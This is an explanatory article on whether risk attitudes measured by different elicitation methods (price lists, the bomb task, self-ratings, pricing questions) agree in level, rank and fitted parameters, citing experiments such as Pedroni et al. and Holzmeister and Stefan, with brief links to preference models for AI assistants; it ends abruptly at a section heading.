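# Do risk attitudes measured in different ways agree, and can preference models learned from them be used in new decisions?

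## What is a risk attitude, and when do two measurements of it agree?

A person's risk attitude is how much expected gain they will give up to avoid, or to take on, uncertainty about the outcome. Economists build it into their theories of insurance, contracts and asset prices. Psychologists study it as a trait that might explain why some people invest in shares or use drugs and others do not. Researchers cannot observe a risk attitude directly, so they infer it from the gambles people choose, the prices they put on gambles, how they play a risky game or how they rate themselves. These procedures are called elicitation methods. *How to reveal people's preferences* (Csermely and Rabas, 2017) counts about 20 that have appeared since the best-known one came out in 2002.

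Suppose a student takes two of these tests in one afternoon. The first lists ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. She keeps choosing the safer gamble for two rows after the riskier one begins to pay more on average, so a researcher would class her as cautious. In the second test, she collects boxes from a grid of 100, one of which hides a bomb that wipes out her winnings. Average winnings peak at 50 boxes and she takes 65, so she looks bold. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan tested 198 real students with four methods. They found that 28.3% made risk-seeking choices in at least one, while the rest were risk-averse in all four. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) found the same kind of inconsistency among 1,507 people across six methods.

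The disagreement matters when a machine chooses on a person's behalf. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one that takes bookings. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant. Nate decides to try for it, while Kate books the mediocre one. An AI assistant would need to know their risk attitudes, as well as their tastes and the odds, to tell which choice each of them would want. If the student's assistant learned her risk attitude from the list of gambles, it would treat her as cautious, but if it learned from the boxes, it would treat her as bold.

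### Expected utility, the coefficient r and the certainty equivalent

The simplest rule for choosing between gambles is to take the one with the highest expected value, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The rule ignores how far apart the payoffs are. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a coin toss that pays 10 or loses 1 has the same expected value, 4.5, as one that pays 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The rule therefore ranks the two tosses equally, even though almost everyone cares which one they face.

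Expected utility theory puts a utility, u(x), in the place of each payoff x and averages those:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, losing a given amount lowers utility more than gaining the same amount raises it, so the person tends to prefer safer options. A common form for the utility curve is u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where x is the payoff and r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When r is 1, the natural logarithm of x is used instead. The person is risk averse if r is above zero and risk seeking if it is below zero. If r is zero, the curve is a straight line and the person is risk neutral. At r = 0.5, utility is twice the square root of the payoff, and the factor of two doesn't affect how options are ranked.

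The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 or nothing, and a person with r = 0.5 values money by its square root. The average square root of the two payoffs is 5, which is also the square root of $25, so her certainty equivalent is $25. She would give up $25 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty. The certainty equivalent is $50 for a risk-neutral person and about $63 for someone with r = −0.5.

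Philosophers, including Clatterbuck and colleagues, sometimes use "utility" to mean how much an outcome is worth to someone, taking everything about it into account. In this sense, Nate and Kate have the same utilities, expected utility theory demands strict neutrality towards risk, and a risk attitude is separate from utility. The coefficient r belongs to the economists' usage, in which the curvature of utility over money represents the risk attitude.

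### Cumulative prospect theory

No value of r can account for some common choices. The economist Maurice Allais published the classic case in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million). The second requires the reverse, so no utility curve can satisfy both.

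Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, can explain why the same person avoids some risks and seeks others. It treats outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, where each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and it gives losses extra weight. It also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are typically too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. Suppose a person counts losses double and distorts nothing else. A coin toss that wins $100 or loses $60 is then worth half of 100 minus half of 120, or −10, to her, so she refuses it although it gains $20 on average. Now suppose she gives a 5% chance a weight of 10%. A ticket with a 5% chance of $100 is then worth $10 to her, twice its expected value, and she appears risk-seeking.

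"Cumulative" refers to how the theory assigns the weights. For gains, the weight of an outcome is the weight on the chance of getting at least that much minus the weight on the chance of getting more. Both of Allais's preferences can hold if the step from 99% to certainty carries more weight than the step from 10% to 11%.

If the theory is right, the same person can be cautious at even odds and take risks on long shots without her preferences changing. Two tests that use different probabilities would then give different values of r, and the disagreement would come from using r to describe her risk attitude.

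### The main elicitation methods

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) contains the best-known price list. A price list is a table of choices in which one option improves from row to row, and the row at which a person switches reveals her risk attitude. In this list, Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both options and rises by ten percentage points with each row. The last two columns below give the average square root of each option's payoff, which a person with r = 0.5 compares.

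| Row | Chance of higher payoff | Expected value, A minus B | Average square root, A (safe) | Average square root, B (risky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.17 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 20% | $0.83 | 1.29 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 30% | $0.50 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 40% | $0.16 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 50% | −$0.18 | 1.34 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 60% | −$0.51 | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 70% | −$0.85 | 1.37 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 80% | −$1.18 | 1.38 | 1.63 |
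| 9 | 90% | −$1.52 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 100% | −$1.85 | 1.41 | 1.96 |

A risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches to B. Someone with r = 0.5 still prefers A at row 6, where A has an expected utility of 1.35 and B has 1.30, although B pays 51 cents more on average. She switches at row 7, where B has an expected utility of 1.47 and A has 1.37, so she makes six safe choices. A researcher who sees six safe choices can conclude only that r lies between 0.41 and 0.68, since every value in that interval produces the same answers.

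About two thirds of Holt and Laury's subjects made more than four safe choices. They also tested whether r stays the same when the stakes change. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the choices of a person with a constant r. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs by 20 without paying them out, the share of subjects with six or more safe choices stayed at 40%, but when they paid the larger sums in cash, it rose to 62%. So even within one method, a value of r measured over a few dollars does not hold for sums of $40 or $77.

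*A theoretical and experimental appraisal of five risk elicitation methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) compares several other methods. In one, made popular by the economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, a person makes a single choice from an ordered list of five coin tosses. The options are a sure €4; €6 or €3; €8 or €2; €10 or €1; and €12 or nothing. Each step along the list adds 50 cents to the expected value and widens the gap between the two outcomes.

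In the investment task, a person receives €4 and chooses how much to invest in a project that has an even chance of returning two and a half times the investment or nothing. She keeps whatever she does not invest. Each euro invested gains 25 cents on average, so a risk-neutral person invests everything.

Pricing methods measure the certainty equivalent directly. The person may name the lowest price at which she would sell a gamble, or the highest at which she would buy it. To give a seller a reason to answer honestly, the experimenter can draw a random offer and complete the sale only if the offer exceeds her stated price. Holzmeister and Stefan instead used a list of choices between a coin toss for €15 or €5 and each of nine sure amounts. The wording of a price question has a large effect on the answer. Holt and Laury cite an experiment in which sellers' prices implied a liking for risk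 and buyers' prices implied an aversion to it, which is partly why they asked people to make choices instead.

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon on a screen adds money to a temporary account, and a burst empties the account. The player usually does not know how likely the next pump is to burst the balloon, so the game involves guessing the odds as well as taking risks. In the similar Columbia Card Task, a player turns over cards, earning a fixed amount for each, until she stops or hits a loss card, which ends the round and costs her a set amount. The bomb task, which Crosetto and Filippin invented, is the game with the 100 boxes, and in it the player knows the odds.

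Self-ratings don't use gambles. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they generally are to take risks. Psychologists call this a propensity measure. They distinguish it from frequency measures, in which people report how often they do particular risky things, and from behavioural measures, which record decisions in a set task.

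One person with one constant r would answer the incentivised methods as follows.

| Method | Risk neutral (r = 0) | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury's price list | 4 safe choices | 6 safe choices |
| Coin toss for €15 or €5 | worth €10.00 | worth €9.33 |
| Five ordered gambles | the fifth (€12 or nothing) | the third (€8 or €2) |
| €4 to invest | €4.00 | €1.33 |
| 100 boxes, one bomb | 50 boxes | 33 boxes |

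The self-rating has no row because a rating such as 6 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any value of r. It may also measure something different. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, note that psychologists usually use "risk preference" to mean a willingness to engage in rewarding activities that could end in loss or harm, while economists more often mean a taste for variable returns, whether or not a loss is possible.

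### What it means for two measurements to agree

The strictest criterion for agreement is that both methods put a person at the same absolute level. The student's answers don't meet it, because her six safe choices imply an r of about 0.5, while her 65 boxes imply about −0.86. Most methods yield an interval, so Holzmeister and Stefan count two answers as stable when their intervals overlap. This test is lenient, since even simulated participants who chose at random produced an average of 1.3 overlaps among the six possible pairs of methods.

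Agreement in rank is a weaker requirement than agreement in level. Suppose everybody takes 30 more boxes than their price-list answers imply. Nobody's levels match, but the person who is most cautious on the price list is still the most cautious with the boxes. Mata and colleagues compare this to intelligence: people keep their places relative to one another for decades, even though a sleepless night or aging can shift their scores. Correlations across people measure this kind of agreement, which psychologists call convergent validity when the measures are meant to capture the same trait. A researcher studying whether bolder people are more likely to smoke may need only rank, but an assistant deciding whether to insure one client's house also needs the level.

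Researchers can also fit a model such as cumulative prospect theory to each method separately and compare the parameters, for instance the extra weight on losses. These might agree even when the choices differ, because a person who weighs losses identically in two tests might still take more risk in the one where she cannot lose anything. The comparison only helps if the model describes how people decide in both tests, and it is not always clear what people treat as a loss. Crosetto and Filippin suggest that even a task with no negative payoffs can give people a reference point, such as a sum they could have had for certain, and that a win below it feels like a loss.

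For a preference model, two methods agree to the extent that the model can predict a person's answers to one from her answers to the other. If scores on one method are higher for everyone by the same amount, the model can correct for the difference using data from people who took both tests. A weak correlation between the methods harms predictions more than a shared shift does. Crosetto and Filippin report a finding by the economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues that self-ratings explain about 6% of the variance in incentivised lottery choices. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.25, which is enough to detect a link in a large sample but far too little to predict what a given person will choose.

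The design of an experiment limits which of these questions it can be used to answer. Crosetto and Filippin gave each subject only one of the incentivised tasks, because someone who faces several may hedge by playing safe in one to balance a risk in another, which would artificially lower the correlations. With their design, one can compare the average r across tasks but can't tell whether the same people are bold in each. Holzmeister and Stefan gave everyone all four tasks and paid out one at random to discourage hedging.

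All of this assumes procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. Economists rely on this assumption whenever they pick one method for convenience and treat the result as the person's risk attitude. Psychologists have known of violations for decades, including preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Holzmeister and Stefan caution that two choices are "inconsistent" only if some theory implies that the same preference should govern both, and procedure invariance is the part of the theory that implies this. Without it, we could conclude only that the student wanted different things from the list and from the boxes.

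### How a model learns preferences from answers

A learned preference model is a function fitted to the answers of a person or group and used to predict what they would prefer. It has to allow for error because people sometimes answer inconsistently. In Holt and Laury's first low-stakes list, 28 of 212 subjects went back to the safe option at least once after switching to the risky one, a pattern that is inconsistent with every value of r.

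The usual remedy is to let the model predict probabilities. It assigns each option a score, and the chance that the person prefers A to B depends on the gap between the two scores. The Bradley-Terry rule, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, uses the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

An option is chosen 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. For the price list, we can use ten times the average square root as the score. At row 6 the safe option leads by about half a point, so the predicted chance that the person chooses it is 62%. At row 7 it trails by about one point, and the chance is 27%. At row 1 the person is almost certain to choose it. To fit the model, we adjust the parameters that determine the scores, here r and the multiplier, to make the person's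 actual answers as probable as possible. Holzmeister and Stefan fit their data this way, but with a normal curve instead of the logistic one.

The multiplier represents how reliably a person picks the option she prefers. With a multiplier of one, the same square roots would give close to even odds at row 6. Holzmeister and Stefan found that the amount of noise in people's choices differed significantly between every pair of their four methods. A model with the right r for a new method could therefore still predict choices with probabilities that are far too close to 0 or 1, or too close to one half.

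In a reward model, the options are an AI system's outputs or actions. People typically compare them in pairs, a neural network learns from these comparisons to score them, and developers then train the system to produce outputs or actions that score highly. The scores affect the system's behaviour in situations that the people who made the comparisons never saw, so it is essential that the model transfers, meaning that it predicts accurately in a format, domain or population from which it had no training data.

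The student's choices show how a model trained on one task can fail to predict behavior in another. When a model with a single r is trained on her price list, it estimates r at about 0.5 and reproduces all ten of her choices, but it predicts that she will stop at 33 boxes, and she takes 65. When it is trained on the boxes instead, it estimates r at about −0.86 and predicts two safe choices on the price list, where she makes six. Repeating the price list ten times would make the first estimate more precise, but the prediction for the boxes would be just as wrong.

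## Do different methods give the same answer for the same person?

In an experiment by Pedroni and colleagues, 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin and completed six tasks that measure risk attitudes through choices. They played the balloon task and the Columbia Card Task and answered a version of Holt and Laury's price list. They also completed six more price lists, a series of lotteries that the computer adjusted to their earlier answers, and a "marbles task", in which they chose between a coin toss and a gamble whose odds were shown by a grid of black and white dots. At the end of the day, the experimenters drew one task at random, and its result raised or lowered a bonus of €10 or 15 Swiss francs. Participants could double the bonus or lose all of it.

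### Agreement in level

Pedroni and colleagues classed a participant as risk-seeking in a task if she took more risk than someone who maximises expected value would. Nobody was risk-seeking in the balloon task, while 79% were in the card task. In the other four tasks, the share was between 16% and 32%. Only 13% of participants were classed the same way in all six tasks.

Even the 13% overstates the agreement, because some people look consistent by chance. Suppose 90% of people are cautious in one task and 80% in another, and behavior in the two tasks is unrelated. Then 72% will still be cautious in both and 2% will be bold in both, so 74% will look consistent.

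To measure how much agreement arises in this way, Pedroni and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" among the participants within each task. This kept the share of each label the same but removed any connection between one person's results in different tasks. Across 1,000 such shuffles, an average of 9% of the shuffled participants were risk-averse in all six tasks, compared with 13% of the real participants. Another 41% were risk-averse in exactly five, compared with 40% of the real ones. A person's six results therefore agreed in level only slightly better than results from six different people.

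These six tasks differ in many ways at once. Some involve losses, some give feedback after every move, and in the balloon task the player must learn the odds. Csermely and Rabas removed most of these differences by giving 96 people in Vienna nine price lists with the same layout and the same expected payoff for a risk-neutral person. They also chose the amounts so that switching at a given row implied the same interval of r in every list. The lists differed only in which number changed from row to row (a payoff, a probability or a sure amount) and in whether one option was a sure amount.

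A person with one constant r should switch at the same row in all nine lists, but the subjects did not. When they chose between a fixed sure amount and a gamble with a changing probability of winning, most appeared strongly risk-seeking. When they chose between two gambles and the higher payoff changed, most appeared risk-averse. Across all the lists, r was about 0.5 lower when one option was a sure amount, which is the difference between a risk-neutral person and someone who makes six safe choices on Holt and Laury's list. It was about 0.3 lower in lists with changing probabilities than in the others.

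Holzmeister and Stefan found differences of a similar size with more varied methods. Their estimates of r for the same 198 students were 0.39 when the students picked one gamble from an ordered list, 0.60 for Holt and Laury's price list, 0.63 for the bomb task and 0.84 for certainty equivalents. How much these differences matter depends on the decision. A person with an r of 0.39 would value a coin toss for $100 or nothing at about $32, while a person with an r of 0.84 would value it at little more than $1. But they would value a coin toss for €15 or €5 at €9.48 and €8.87.

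The students' intervals for r overlapped in 2.8 of the six pairs of methods on average, compared with 1.3 for random choice. Holzmeister and Stefan then used the same idea as Pedroni's shuffle to build virtual students, drawing each of the four choices independently from the real answers to that task. The virtual students' overlaps looked much like the real students'. Virtual students with a single underlying r had overlapping intervals more often than the real students did, even when Holzmeister and Stefan randomly varied r from task to task by as much as it differed between people.

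### Agreement in rank

If the methods only shift everyone's scores up or down, the most risk-tolerant people in one task should still be the most risk-tolerant in the next. In Pedroni's data, all 15 rank correlations between tasks were positive but weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.34. The highest was between the two price-list methods. The lowest were between the balloon and marbles tasks, and between Holt and Laury's list and the card task.

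If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between two tasks is 0.34, the bolder of two randomly chosen participants in one task will also be the bolder one in the other about 61% of the time. With a correlation of 0.06, this falls to 52%, barely better than guessing.

Holzmeister and Stefan found somewhat higher rank correlations, between 0.22 and 0.37 for the six pairs of methods. They warn against reading too much into such figures, since even perfectly stable preferences can produce weak rank correlations when one task separates people whom another groups together.

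Only 11% of the correlations among Csermely and Rabas's nine lists and two self-ratings were significant at the strict threshold they used, even though the lists look almost alike. Holt and Laury's list had no significant correlation with any other measure. This is partly because the sample was small. With 96 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.33 to pass that threshold, so most correlations of the size that Pedroni and colleagues found would have failed too. The result shows that similar lists are not interchangeable, but their rankings may still be related.

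Students and young adults playing for a few euros may not be typical. In *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) studied people with more at stake, surveying 1,601 members of the pension fund for the Dutch construction industry. The sample resembles the fund's membership but is far from a cross-section of the country, since 95% were men and the average age was 59. The questions were hypothetical but concerned pensions of a realistic size. In one task, members made five successive choices between two pensions. The first choice was between an even chance of €2,380 or €2,080 a month and an even chance of €3,270 or €2,050. In another task, they picked one of four pensions, each also with even odds of two amounts.

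In the third task, called convex time budgets, members divided €10,000 between a payment in one year and a payment five or ten years later, and whatever they postponed earned interest. Someone whose utility curve bends sharply gains little from adding money to an already large payment, so she spreads the money over both dates, while someone with a nearly straight curve puts it all on the date that gives her the better deal. The researchers can therefore estimate both r and the person's patience from the split.

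The median r was 5.55 in the five successive choices, 3.11 in the choice among four pensions and 0.23 in the time budgets. The first two tasks, which involved uncertain pensions, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with each other, higher than any in the student samples. The time budgets had a correlation of 0.01 with each of them.

Both payments in the time budgets are certain, so the budgets measure a risk attitude only if the same utility curve governs how people spread money over time and how they deal with uncertainty. The correlations of 0.01 are strong evidence against that assumption. They are much weaker evidence on whether two measures of willingness to take risks agree, for which the relevant figure is 0.46.

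### Agreement in fitted parameters

Pedroni and colleagues also checked whether the parameters of cumulative prospect theory agreed across tasks. They fitted the theory separately to each participant's choices in the price lists, the adaptive lotteries and the card task. These three tasks cover a wide range of gains, losses and probabilities.

The parameters agreed no better across tasks than the choices did. The median weight on losses was 1.36 times the weight on gains in the price lists and 1.64 times in the adaptive lotteries. In the card task it was 0.43 times, as if the same people minded losing less than they enjoyed winning. At the median sensitivity to payoff size, doubling a payoff increased its worth by about 54% in one of the two lottery tasks, 82% in the other and 7% in the card task. People's rankings on the parameters also changed between tasks, with no rank correlation between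 two tasks above 0.12.

Many people's choices were best described by different models in different tasks. Pedroni and colleagues compared three models for every participant in each task: prospect theory, which describes how people weigh probabilities and losses; expected utility theory; and a model of random choice. Prospect theory fitted best for 81% of people in the price lists, 36% in the adaptive lotteries and 55% in the card task. Expected utility theory fitted best for about half of people in the adaptive lotteries, and random choice for more than a third in the card task.

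Only 17% of participants had the same best model in all three tasks, and for all of them it was prospect theory. We would expect about 16% if a person's best model in one task were unrelated to their best model in the others, which is the product of the shares of participants for whom prospect theory was best in each task. Risk taking was no more strongly correlated between tasks among these 253 people than among everyone else.

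### Deliberate choices or random ones

People could choose inconsistently because they understand the tasks and want different things in each, or because they are confused. Holzmeister and Stefan present evidence for the first explanation. Right after each task, they had the students rate how risky their decision was from 1 to 7. The ratings closely tracked the estimates of r. On average, students rated their choices as riskier in the tasks where they had taken more risk, and each extra point on the scale went with an r about 0.13 lower.

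Holzmeister and Stefan argue from this that it is wrong to call the behaviour inconsistent. If a student had one stable attitude and all four tasks measured it, she should find her choices about equally risky in each task. If she can tell that she took more risk in one task, it would be strange if she did so against her own preferences. So either her attitude changes from task to task or procedure invariance fails. They cannot tell from their data which is true, because any test of stable attitudes assumes procedure invariance, and any test of procedure invariance assumes stable attitudes. Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, since students who were better with numbers, or who understood the tasks better, were no more stable.

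The ratings show that students could see how risky their chosen gambles were, but not whether a student noticed the mismatch between her own answers or would stand by all four if she did. To find out, an experimenter would have to show her the choices side by side and let her revise them.

Goossens and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about their pension fund members. They simulated 10,000 people who each had a single r and completed the three tasks. For each person, they counted how many of the other two tasks gave an r compatible with the one implied by the choice among four pensions, so the highest possible score was 2. The simulated people averaged 1.97 when they always followed their own r, while the real members averaged 0.63. The simulated average fell to about 0.9 when half of the people answered each task at random, and to 0.49 when all of them did. A second measure,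 based on how people ranked across the tasks, matched the real data almost exactly when half answered at random. Goossens and colleagues conclude that at least half of the members may have been choosing at random, because they were confused or did not know their own preferences.

There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion. The simulation assumes that each person has one r for all three tasks, so disagreement between tasks can only come from error. People who sincerely had a different attitude in each task would produce just as much disagreement. The simulations with half random answers also spread the values of r from the time budgets too widely, with a standard deviation above 8, compared with 1.7 in the real data. And if half the answers to every task were random, the time budget results should still have correlated somewhat with those from the other two tasks, because of the people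 who answered sincerely. The members typically said they were "sure" of their answers, and leaving out those who rushed through the questionnaire hardly changed the results.

Some of the members were probably confused, though. White-collar workers, younger members and people with higher incomes gave more stable answers than the rest. Perhaps students who are used to experiments mostly choose deliberately, and many older workers facing unfamiliar pension questions do not.

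### Self-ratings, reported activities and set tasks

Apart from the two self-ratings in Csermely and Rabas's study, these experiments compare choices only with other choices. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) also included other kinds of measure in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They collected the raw data of 33 long-running panels, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They sorted the measures into propensity measures (self-ratings), frequency measures (reports of behaviour such as smoking, drinking and speeding) and behavioural measures (mostly choices between gambles).

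The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. The averages within each category were higher: 0.41 for propensity measures, 0.21 for frequency measures and 0.20 for behavioural ones. Averages between categories were around 0.1 or lower. So people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks help us predict their answers to similar questions, but barely help us predict which gambles they would choose.

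Two measures agreed best when they matched in both category and domain, such as two self-ratings about health. Behavioural measures agreed with each other only half as well as propensity measures did, even though nearly all the behavioural measures concern money, while the propensity measures cover health, work, driving, sport and social life.

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports the same ordering in the Basel and Berlin sessions, where participants also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes and habits. The tasks and questionnaires together gave 39 measures for each person. In the table, reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

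| | Propensity | Frequency | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within the category, Bagaïni and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average correlation within the category, Frey and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with the same measure six months later, Frey and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Frey and colleagues nevertheless make the best case that people do have a general risk attitude. They borrowed their method from research on intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor. The statistical model splits each score into three parts. One part comes from a general factor, R, which can affect every measure. Another comes from a narrower factor shared by only a cluster of measures, such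 as those about sport and adventure. The rest is unique to the measure.

The general factor, R, explained much of the variation in several propensity measures and in reports of risky activities such as smoking, but little or none of the variation in the behavioural measures. Several of the behavioural measures shared only a separate, narrower factor for choices between lotteries. When Frey and colleagues kept only the measures that fitted the model well, 13 of the 39 remained, and none of them was behavioural.

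R is also stable over time. When 109 participants returned after six months, their two scores on R correlated at 0.85, higher than for almost any single measure. A score that combines many answers is usually steadier than one answer because random errors partly cancel out. Frey and colleagues point out that this cannot fully explain R's stability, since combining several lottery tasks into one factor did not improve stability much. The self-ratings seem to reflect something that lasts for months.

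The factor, R, is modest in size. The whole model accounted for 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Comparable models account for about 50% of the variation in intelligence tests.

R could also reflect how people see or present themselves. Every measure that loads on it is a self-report, and someone who likes to think of herself as daring may answer all the questionnaires accordingly. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence from research on impulsivity, where self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with acquaintances' judgements, while behavioural tasks correlated with those judgements at only about 0.1. If self-reports were only self-flattery, acquaintances should not agree with them so well. This is a reasonable answer, but the evidence concerns a related trait, and acquaintances may have based their opinions partly on what the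 person says about herself.

Pedroni and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Frey and colleagues, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same sessions. They suggest that people construct their preferences when asked for them, and that the method affects the result. The two papers are compatible because R describes what self-reports have in common, while the pessimistic conclusion is about choices in set tasks. Pedroni and colleagues still thought it too early to rule out a general attitude, partly because the correlations between their six tasks were all positive.

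### Stability over time

If a method gives different answers when the same person repeats it, it can't consistently agree with another method. Csermely and Rabas gave each subject three of the nine price lists a second time, about half an hour later and without telling them. The rank correlation between the first and second answers ranged from 0.16 to 0.51, depending on the list, and was 0.23 for Holt and Laury's list. Only about 32 people repeated any given list, so the correlation for each list is a rough estimate. Half an hour is too short for anyone's attitude to risk to change much, so most of the change in answers must come from something else.

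To separate random error from real change over longer periods, Bagaïni and colleagues looked at how the correlation between two tests falls as the time between them grows. If answers contain a lot of random error, the correlation is low even after a short gap, whereas if people really change, it starts high and declines over the years. Correlations for propensity and frequency measures start fairly high and drop substantially over the years, which suggests real change. Those for behavioural measures are low from the start, which suggests a lot of random error, and so have less room to fall.

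Reliability varied widely by topic. It was 0.91 for reports about smoking but 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour. Behavioural measures varied less, from 0.21 for insurance choices to 0.33 for investment choices. Measures that combine several questions or trials were considerably more reliable than single questions. This may be why the tasks in Basel and Berlin, in which people pumped 30 balloons or played 84 rounds of cards, gave more consistent results after six months than most of the Vienna lists did after half an hour.

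Self-ratings are more stable in middle age than in youth or old age, and psychologists find the same pattern for personality traits. On average, self-ratings and reported activities are somewhat less stable than the major personality traits, and behavioural measures are less stable even than people's reports of their moods and emotions.

These comparisons span months and years, so they could miss changes that come and go within days. Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, looked for such changes in 2020 by collecting answers daily from 2,266 people. They used convex time budgets and simpler methods, and compared the results with the daily change in the number of COVID-19 patients in the country's hospitals. Estimated risk aversion rose and fell with the hospital figures, which they attribute to fear and uncertainty. Preferences looked stable when they compared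 whole waves of the survey instead of days.

However, *Time-varying risk and time preferences* reports that the simpler methods detected no variation. Goossens and Knoef conclude that only a fine-grained method can detect the changes. The hospital figures may instead have changed how people wanted to spread money over time, which the time budgets measure directly, without changing their willingness to gamble. This is hard to rule out because time budgets and gambles showed no correlation among the pension fund members.

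These changes were small compared with the difference between methods. In *COVID-19 Crisis* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, Goossens and Knoef estimated that an unusually large daily rise in hospital patients (two standard deviations) increased r by 0.11. Among Holzmeister and Stefan's students, switching from the single choice among gambles to the certainty equivalents raised the estimate of r by 0.45, about four times as much.

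## How does the form of the question change the answer?

Some of the disagreement between methods follows a regular pattern. For example, people may be offered two bets with almost the same expected value. The "P bet", named for its high probability, has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The "$ bet", named for its large prize, has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. Many people who choose the P bet still put a higher price on the $ bet, which is called a preference reversal.

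### Preference reversals

Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $3.90 and the $ bet at $6. If her prices are certainty equivalents, she values the P bet the same as $3.90 and the $ bet the same as $6. Since she prefers the P bet, she must also prefer $3.90 to $6, which is absurd. No utility curve can account for this. Cumulative prospect theory can't either, as long as her reference point stays the same, because it gives each bet a single value. A better theory of risky choice might reconcile answers from tests that use different gambles, but here only the question changes.

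In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested a prediction based on their earlier work, which had found that people's choices and ratings depended mainly on a gamble's probabilities, while their prices depended mainly on the amounts of money. They predicted that people would choose one bet but put a higher price on another. To test this, they built pairs of bets in which the probabilities favoured one bet and the prize favoured the other. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined choosing between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the second, 66 students named the highest price they would pay, again without playing. In the third, 14 students named selling prices and then played the bets for money on a roulette wheel.

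| | Selling, imaginary | Buying, imaginary | Selling, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Priced the $ bet higher after choosing the P bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Priced the P bet higher after choosing the $ bet | 6% | 27% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 73% of the students reversed every time they chose a P bet, and 83% never reversed in the opposite direction. Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation because it should produce both kinds of reversal, although this argument is less simple if prices are noisier than choices.

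These figures also show how badly choices can predict prices. A model that predicts each student will put the higher price on the bet she chose would be right for 54% of the pairs in the first experiment. A model that ignores her choices and always guesses the $ bet would be right for 88%. In the experiment with real money, the first model would be right for 63% of the pairs and the second for 70%.

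Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. After each choice in the first experiment, the students rated the strength of their preference from 1 to 4. Those who had chosen the P bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

In the real-money experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried to rule out haste and confusion. Each student chose from the six pairs three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier choices and invited him to change his mind. He then priced every bet three times, with similar reminders. One student, interviewed in a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, chose a P bet over a $ bet all three times, but priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. At the start of the interview, Lichtenstein asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices, and he said he was.

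Economists suspected that the psychologists' methods were at fault. Grether and Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), ran experiments openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals still occurred after they changed the method. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, both for favourable bets and for bets that lose money on average.

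These percentages don't measure how often people would reverse on ordinary gambles, because Lichtenstein and Slovic chose the bets to produce reversals. The second experiment used a more varied set of 49 pairs, and its reversals were less lopsided, although the change from selling to buying prices also contributed.

### Why choices and prices weigh things differently

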